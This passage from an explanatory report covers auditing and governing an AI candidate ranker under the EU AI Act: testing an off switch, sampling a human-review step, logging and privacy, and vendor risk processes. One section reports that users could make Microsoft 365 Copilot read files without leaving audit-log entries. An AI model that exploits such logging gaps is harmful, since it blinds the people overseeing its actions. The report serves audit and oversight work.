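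Janssen's general rule is that a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about an event only if it links the event to the relevant legal category, for example by marking a file as personal data. The record must also include the relationship on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over the action and when that authority ended. If either is missing, recording more events of the same kind doesn't supply it.

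Put that way, the argument is close to a truism, because no one can use a record to prove a fact it doesn't contain. Janssen acknowledges that the rule would be trivial if companies' logs already contained this information. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three groups of experts would answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but has no results yet. The rule covers only findings about particular events, so it doesn't help with questions such as whether the ranker is fair. A record that meets the rule could still be incomplete or false.

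The argument is still useful because it identifies specific data that vendors could add to their logs. For each agent action, the software could record who was able to stop it, whether that person was signed in, and how long the action could still be stopped. An auditor could also combine the log with a staff rota, but a rota shows only who was scheduled to work.

### Auditing an off switch

Suppose an employer turned off the ranker for its whole tenant on 3 February at 09:00 and turned it on again on 20 April at 14:00. The vendor's manual promises that a change takes effect within five minutes. An auditor could check the switch like this:

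1. **Test the design.** In a test tenant, she uploads an invented résumé and confirms that the ranker grades it. She then turns the ranker off, waits five minutes, uploads another and confirms that no grade appears and no call goes to the model.
2. **Get the history of the setting.** She checks who made each change and whether that person was allowed to.
3. **Compare every call with the setting.** She takes the log of the ranker's calls to the model and looks for any between 3 February and 20 April.
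4. **Check that the logs are complete.** She changes a setting and triggers a call herself, then sees whether both appear.

In the third step she finds three calls. Two came at 09:02 and 09:04 on 3 February, within the promised delay, so they aren't failures. The third came at 02:15 on 11 March. The vendor discovers that a nightly job had regraded an old application even though the ranker was off. The switch was well designed for new applications but didn't cover that job.

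A computer can compare every call with the setting, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. But the result is only as reliable as the two logs, which is why she needs the fourth step.

### When entries are missing

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, was testing a product that relied on Microsoft 365 Copilot's entries in the customer's audit log. He noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without leaving the expected entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a user could cause this gap on purpose and reports that it could also happen by chance. A researcher at another company, Zenity, had reported the problem about a year earlier.

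Microsoft fixed the fault in August and rated it "important", below "critical". It didn't issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability, and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. It said that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that this fix would reach them automatically. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft informed neither those affected nor the public.

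Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for the fix, since customers didn't have to install anything, but they still needed to know that logs from before 18 August might be incomplete. A company that had used those logs to conclude that a departing employee never opened the salary files could have been wrong, and the fix didn't restore the missing entries. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that nobody had reported direct harm. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a company would have used the missing entries to detect such harm.

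Records of settings changes can go missing too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents didn't log four kinds of administrative change that its documentation listed as logged. These included publishing an agent, changing how users sign in to it, and changing its conversation logging. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but two of the changes later stopped appearing reliably in the logs. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it benefits from such findings, but it published its method and timeline.

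Auditors can copy Datadog's method, which was to make each change itself, wait 24 hours for the entries to appear in the log, and compare the result with the documented list. The relapse shows why they should repeat the test after a fix. For the HR product, the employer could also ask for a contract term requiring the vendor to report any known gap in the logs, including the dates affected.

### Auditing a review step

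Suppose the employer's review step requires a recruiter to read the résumé and record a decision with a reason before the software rejects anyone graded D. Over a year, the software rejected 2,400 such applicants. The auditor can't read every case closely, so she takes a sample.

Auditors can miss a failing control if they test too few cases. If a control fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a control that fails in 5% of cases, a sample of 25 contains no failures 28% of the time.

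| Control fails in | Chance that 25 cases show no failure | 60 cases | 300 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of cases | 7% | 0.2% | Almost zero |
| 5% of cases | 28% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% of cases | 78% | 55% | 5% |

A sample of 60 with no failures is therefore decent evidence that the step fails in fewer than 5% of cases, but only weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%. For this employer, a 1% failure rate would mean that the software rejected 24 people without the required review.

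These figures apply when the auditor picks cases at random from the whole year. If she takes 25 cases from five days, and the step failed completely on 5% of days because a temporary recruiter skipped it, she has a 77% chance of missing the problem.

She also needs to sample from the rejections and look for the review behind each one, because a sample of completed reviews would miss any rejection that nobody reviewed. Preferably, she takes the rejections from the list of emails that the software sent, since that list doesn't depend on the recruiters' records.

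For each of 60 rejections, she checks whether:

- a named recruiter had the training and authority on that date;
- the recruiter opened the résumé before deciding;
- the reason refers to this applicant;
- the rejection went out after the decision.

She finds two failures. In one, the email went out three minutes before the recruiter's decision, and in the other, the recruiter had lost the authority to change grades a week earlier. Two out of 60 is 3.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 11.5%, or roughly 10 to 280 of the year's rejections. She should find out what caused each failure and then search all 2,400 cases for emails sent before the decision. A computer can do that search in seconds.

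The other 58 cases passed, which shows that recruiters followed the procedure but not that they made good decisions. If a recruiter opened each résumé for four seconds and wrote "not enough experience" every time, the auditor should report that, even though the employer's rule sets no minimum time. To learn whether recruiters would have noticed a wrong D, the employer needs to test them with planted errors.

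### Detailed logs and employees' privacy

The records needed for this audit also contain a lot of personal information. The ranker's log contains applicants' career histories, and the agent's log contains pay and perhaps reasons for absence. The times at which recruiters open and close résumés show how fast each one works and when they take breaks.

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act doesn't override this. Its six-month minimum for keeping logs is subject to other EU and national law, "in particular" data protection law, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a legal baseline for planning retention. An employer therefore has a reason to keep the ranker's logs for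 six months, but not to keep everything in them indefinitely.

The employer can reduce the conflict by logging a reference to the résumé and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, instead of a second copy. The résumé would then be in one place, with one deletion date. But an auditor can't work out from the fingerprint what the recruiter read. Once the employer deletes the résumé, the auditor can confirm that a review happened but can no longer judge it, so the employer should schedule the audit before the deletion date. If an applicant has challenged her rejection, the employer may need to keep her file longer.

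If managers use review times to rank recruiters, recruiters have a reason to leave résumés open while they do something else, which would make the data unreliable for the auditor. To protect recruiters as well as the data, the employer should tell them what the log contains, limit who can read it, and rule out its use in appraisals. An AI feature that used these logs to evaluate recruiters could itself be high-risk under point 4(b) of Annex III.

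The employer can also replace recruiters' names with codes. The auditor would see that "reviewer 7" decided 40 of the cases. Someone in HR who holds the key could confirm that reviewer 7 had the necessary training and authority on each date. The auditor would need the name only if something had gone wrong.

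## How does a vendor run oversight from first proposal to retirement?

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and responsibilities for building, releasing and monitoring it. Suppose the invented HR vendor is developing its candidate ranker for release in early 2028, after the high-risk rules start to apply. It might divide the work like this:

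| Stage | Who decides | Decision | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | Product manager | What the ranker is for, and whether to propose it | An entry with its purpose, owner, model and risk class |
| Risk assessment | Risk lead | Which harms are possible and how much risk is acceptable | A risk file, with limits set before testing |
| Oversight measures | Design lead, with the risk lead's approval | What the software enforces and what customers must do | The design and the test results |
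| Release | Product director, unless the risk lead halts it | Release, delay or abandon | A signed decision that lists the open problems |
| Customer notice | Head of customer support | When customers can turn the ranker on and what they need to know first | The dated notice and the version of the manual |
| Monitoring | Risk lead | Whether the results are still within the limits | A monthly report |
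| Incident | Any engineer on call can stop the ranker; the risk lead decides when to restart it | Stop, report, fix, restart | An incident file |
| Model change | Engineering lead, with the risk lead's approval | Whether a new model can replace the old one | A comparison of the two and updated documents |
| Withdrawal | Product director | When the ranker ends and what the vendor keeps | A list of what the vendor deleted, kept and handed over |

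A small vendor could give several of these roles to one person, but the person who wants to launch the ranker shouldn't be the only one who approves its risks.

### What EN 18286 adds

The European standard for such a system is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Its listing in the EU's Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. A vendor that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers, but not with the human oversight requirements of Article 14.

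The October 2025 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* requires a vendor's top management to assign responsibilities and define who has decision-making authority for every AI system the procedures cover, although the final text may differ. One specific role must be responsible for overseeing the vendor's risk management and approving the measures that reduce risk. The vendor can outsource the work but remains responsible for it.

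iTeh's *prEN 18286*, a sample of the draft, explains that "quality" here means compliance with the AI Act, whereas the general quality standard ISO 9001 also covers customers' expectations. If several employers asked for a setting that hides everyone with a D, adding it would please them, but the vendor would first have to check whether recruiters could still oversee the ranker.

### How much risk is acceptable?

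Vendors can set their own risk limits under prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management. The May version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires the vendor to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It treats risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The draft was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

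For the ranker, the main harm is that someone who could do the job loses an interview because of a wrong D. Before testing, the vendor might decide to accept this for at most 2% of suitable applicants. If tests then show that the ranker gives a D to 6% of them and that recruiters catch half of those mistakes, 3% would still lose an interview.

The standard has an order of preference for reducing a risk like this, which VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) describes as:

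1. a safer design, such as fixing the part of the ranker that misreads résumés with two columns;
2. protective measures, such as software that won't reject anyone until a recruiter has opened the résumé;
3. information and training, such as a warning in the manual.

Human review could belong to the second or third step. The software can enforce a rule that recruiters open each résumé, but a request to "use good judgement" is only information.

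If the vendor fixes the design and wrong Ds fall from 6% to 4%, recruiters would have to catch half of them to meet the 2% limit. If they catch only a quarter in everyday work, 3% of suitable applicants still end up with a wrong D. A vendor that relies on reviewers to meet its limit therefore has to keep measuring how many errors they catch. VDE notes that if the risk is still unacceptable after all these measures, the vendor is not allowed to put the system on the market.

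One weakness of this process is that the vendor chooses the limit. One vendor could accept 2% and a competitor 10%, and both could follow the process correctly. However, a single limit for every AI system would make little sense, because a bad grade and a faulty medical device do different kinds of harm. Writing the limit down before testing at least prevents the vendor from choosing whatever figure the ranker achieves, and it gives authorities something specific to challenge.

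The people at risk could help set the limit. CEN-CENELEC's quality draft gives recruitment as an example of when it is essential to consult workers and their representatives, to learn which effects to investigate. The draft recommends this but doesn't require it. Existing employees may not know much about what happens to rejected applicants, so the vendor should try to talk to some applicants as well.

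### Who can halt a release

The risk lead needs the power to stop the ranker's release even if the sales team has already promised it to customers. The simplest way to enforce this is in the software, where the vendor's release flag stays off until both the product director and the risk lead have recorded their approval.

If they disagree, the chief executive decides and must record the reason in writing. This weakens the risk lead's veto, but someone has to make the final decision. The written record can discourage overrides, because few executives would want an authority to read that they ignored a known fault to meet a deadline.

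Staff may also know about problems that their managers haven't reported. CEN-CENELEC's draft suggests an optional channel for raising concerns, with confidentiality or anonymity and protection from reprisals. At a vendor where one person runs both the product and the risk assessment, this channel may be the only internal check.

Sometimes a vendor will have a good reason to make an exception to its own rules. Suppose the company requires a planted-error test with recruiters from three customers before any release, but only two customers have taken part. The risk lead could approve this exception:

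- **Rule:** three customers must take part in the test.
- **Reason:** the third customer has postponed its test until May.
- **Temporary safeguard:** only the two customers that took part can use the ranker.
- **Approved by:** the risk lead, at the product manager's request.
- **Expires:** 31 May, when the ranker turns off unless the vendor has completed the test.

Without the automatic expiry, people could easily forget the exception, and the two-customer test would become normal practice. Extending the exception should require a new decision with a new reason. The vendor can waive only its own rules this way, so if Article 14 requires a stop button, nobody at the vendor can approve a release without one.

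### After the release

Before customers turn the ranker on, they need the manual and enough notice to train recruiters. The vendor also has to know which version each customer is using. CEN-CENELEC's quality draft requires the vendor to link each version to its documentation and to be able to trace the companies it supplied. This can be difficult in SaaS because a gradual rollout may give two customers different versions on the same day.

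The vendor then has to monitor the ranker for as long as anyone uses it. The vendor can see the grades in its own software, but some employers record interviews and job offers elsewhere. If the vendor can't detect problems without the customer's help, the draft requires it to put monitoring requirements in the manual where this is necessary to reduce risk. The manual may also have to include measures that let affected people contribute to the monitoring. For example, an employer could give rejected applicants an address for reporting that the ranker had misread a résumé.

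The draft also requires the vendor to define in advance what counts as a breach, which can be a single event, several events within a set period, or a gradual change. For the ranker, one rejection email sent without a decision might count as a breach, while wrong grades might count only if recruiters correct more than 8% of Ds in a month.

Suppose an employer reports that the ranker almost always gives a D to women returning from parental leave. The engineer on call can turn the ranker off for every tenant within minutes, without asking anyone. Recruiters then see applicants in order of application. Turning the ranker back on takes longer, because the risk lead first has to approve the fix and the new test results. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a ranker that is still faulty could keep applicants from getting a job, whereas an unnecessary stop takes up some of recruiters'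 time.

If the grades breached EU discrimination law, the breach could be a serious incident. Under the draft, the vendor must investigate whether the ranker caused the incident and report as soon as it finds a causal link or considers one reasonably plausible. The deadlines are two days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The vendor can send an incomplete report first.

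The ranker would normally fall under the 15-day deadline. But Article 73 of the Act also sets a two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", which involves harm to people in several EU countries. A fault in shared software could easily qualify, so the vendor's procedure should include the shorter deadline. The vendor should count from 3 May, when the employer's report arrived, not from the end of its investigation.

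The fix doesn't help the women whom employers have already rejected, so the vendor has to find the affected grades and tell each employer which applications to look at again. The draft also requires the vendor to consider whether the same fault could occur elsewhere, such as in the records agent if both features use the same résumé reader.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the model supplier announces on 1 March that it will retire the ranker's model on 30 June. The engineering lead takes 2,000 old applications that experienced recruiters have graded and runs them through the old model and its replacement:

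| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grades that match the recruiters' | 86% | 89% |
| Suitable applicants who wrongly get a D | 4% | 3% |
| Suitable applicants with a career break who wrongly get a D | 6% | 13% |

The new model is better on average but much worse for people with a career break. If the vendor had looked only at the first two rows, it would have released the model. The risk lead halts the change because the company's limits apply to each group as well as overall.

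The vendor now has until 30 June to fix the problem. If it can't, it should turn the ranker off and let recruiters work from an unsorted list. It shouldn't approve an exception just because the deadline is close, since the supplier's timetable has no effect on whether the grades are fair.

The vendor also has to decide whether the new model is a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the vendor didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. CEN-CENELEC's quality draft describes how vendors can plan changes by documenting what may change, the tests and limits a new version must meet, how they will inform users, and the combined effect of several changes.

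For the ranker, the plan might allow a newer model from the same supplier if the grading criteria stay the same and every group's error rate stays within the limits. This model doesn't meet those conditions, so the plan doesn't cover it. Planning is worthwhile because suppliers replace models often, but a vendor could abuse it by describing almost any future change as planned. The draft links this option mainly to systems that keep learning. It also mentions "other situations", but a vendor shouldn't assume an authority will accept a plan for replacing the whole model.

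The draft requires the vendor to validate even modifications that are not substantial before releasing them. For a product that changes every week, this is practical only if most of the tests run automatically.

A supplier may also change a model's behaviour without announcing it. The draft covers both planned and unintended changes, and requires vendors to monitor and re-evaluate their suppliers. The HR vendor could run the same 200 résumés through the ranker every night and alert the risk lead if an unusual number of grades change. It should also use a fixed version of the model if the supplier offers one, so that an update can't reach customers before the vendor has tested it.

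### Withdrawing the ranker

Before turning off the flag to retire the feature, the vendor could stop offering grades for new vacancies and give customers a date by which to finish the existing ones, to avoid leaving vacancies half graded.

Customers also need to export their records before they lose access, because a rejected applicant may ask for an explanation months later. The vendor then closes the ranker's account with the model supplier and checks that no background job still uses it.

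CEN-CENELEC's draft requires a mechanism for destroying or archiving data at the end of a system's life. But Article 18 of the AI Act requires the vendor to keep the technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. That documentation describes the ranker and its tests, so the vendor usually doesn't have to keep applicants' résumés with it.

### The shorter path for the summariser

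The meeting summariser doesn't need most of this. The product manager adds it to the inventory with its owner, model supplier and purpose, and notes why it isn't high-risk. A privacy specialist checks what happens to the transcripts. An engineer tests the off switch, and the product manager approves the release. The vendor notifies customers before the feature arrives and has someone who can turn it off.

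This might take a few days instead of several months. When the supplier updates the model, the engineer could compare 50 old summaries with new ones and look for invented decisions or missing tasks, without checking error rates for different groups of applicants.

The inventory entry still matters because the summariser's purpose could change. If the sales team starts promoting it for job interviews, the entry should trigger a new classification. The vendor could make this automatic by requiring the product manager to approve any new use that appears in an advertisement or demonstration.

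### What two real vendors publish

Microsoft and Workday have both described how they govern AI, but outsiders can check only part of what they say.

The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, requires teams to assess a system's impact early in development and to update the assessment at least once a year and before each new release stage. Teams must also plan how to evaluate whether people can carry out their oversight tasks in realistic use, which is more than the AI Act's text clearly requires. The standard is public, but the completed assessments for products such as Copilot are not, so outsiders can't tell how often a failed evaluation has delayed a release.

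Workday has relied more on outside assessors. It announced in June 2025 that one firm had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001 and another had assessed its programme against NIST's framework. A customer can check the certificate's scope, but neither assessment shows whether HiredScore's grades are fair or whether recruiters correct them. The Mobley lawsuit could eventually make some of Workday's internal records public, which would reveal more than either vendor has published.

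Outsiders can sometimes check the results of a vendor's process without seeing the process itself. Datadog, for example, compared Microsoft's documentation with the entries in its logs. A customer can also check whether promised notices arrive and whether a retired feature stops working.

It is also hard to tell how common good programmes are. In a 2025 IAPP survey, 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance. But an organisation can be working on it without a complete inventory, a named owner for each feature or a tested off switch.

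### Does this favour large vendors?

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected human oversight to cost users €5,000 to €8,000 a year in time, depending on the use.

The last figure, €8,000, looks low for an employer with many applicants. At €40 an hour, it pays for 200 hours, or ten minutes on each of 1,200 résumés. Spending ten minutes on each résumé would cost a company with 10,000 applicants a year more than eight times as much.

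The estimate per system also leaves out much of a new vendor's spending. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the lower set-up cost, a vendor with 20 high-risk features could spread the expense at €9,650 per feature, while a vendor with only the ranker would pay the full €193,000 for that feature. These figures are from 2021, before the standard existed, and a vendor that already has good procedures would pay less.

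So the objection that the rules favour large vendors is at least partly right. Large companies can also more easily afford lawyers, testing specialists, and staff who follow every change in the standards. The standards themselves cost little by comparison. DIN sells the draft standard on risk management from €173.40.

Smaller vendors get some relief. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as SMEs. Maximum fines are also lower for SMEs. According to iTeh's sample of the quality draft, a vendor can take its size into account when carrying out the requirements, provided it keeps the necessary rigour and level of protection.

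Shorter forms reduce paperwork, but not the testing needed to find out whether recruiters catch wrong grades. A ten-person vendor needs about as many test applications as a large one to detect the same error rate. Exempting it from the tests would be unfair to applicants, because a wrong D can keep someone from getting a job whatever the size of the company that built the ranker.

Sharing the cost of testing would probably do more for small vendors. An industry association or a public body could maintain a set of realistic but invented résumés with agreed grades, and let small vendors use it with several customers' recruiters. The organisation would have to keep some of the résumés secret and replace them regularly, or vendors could tune their rankers to pass the test.
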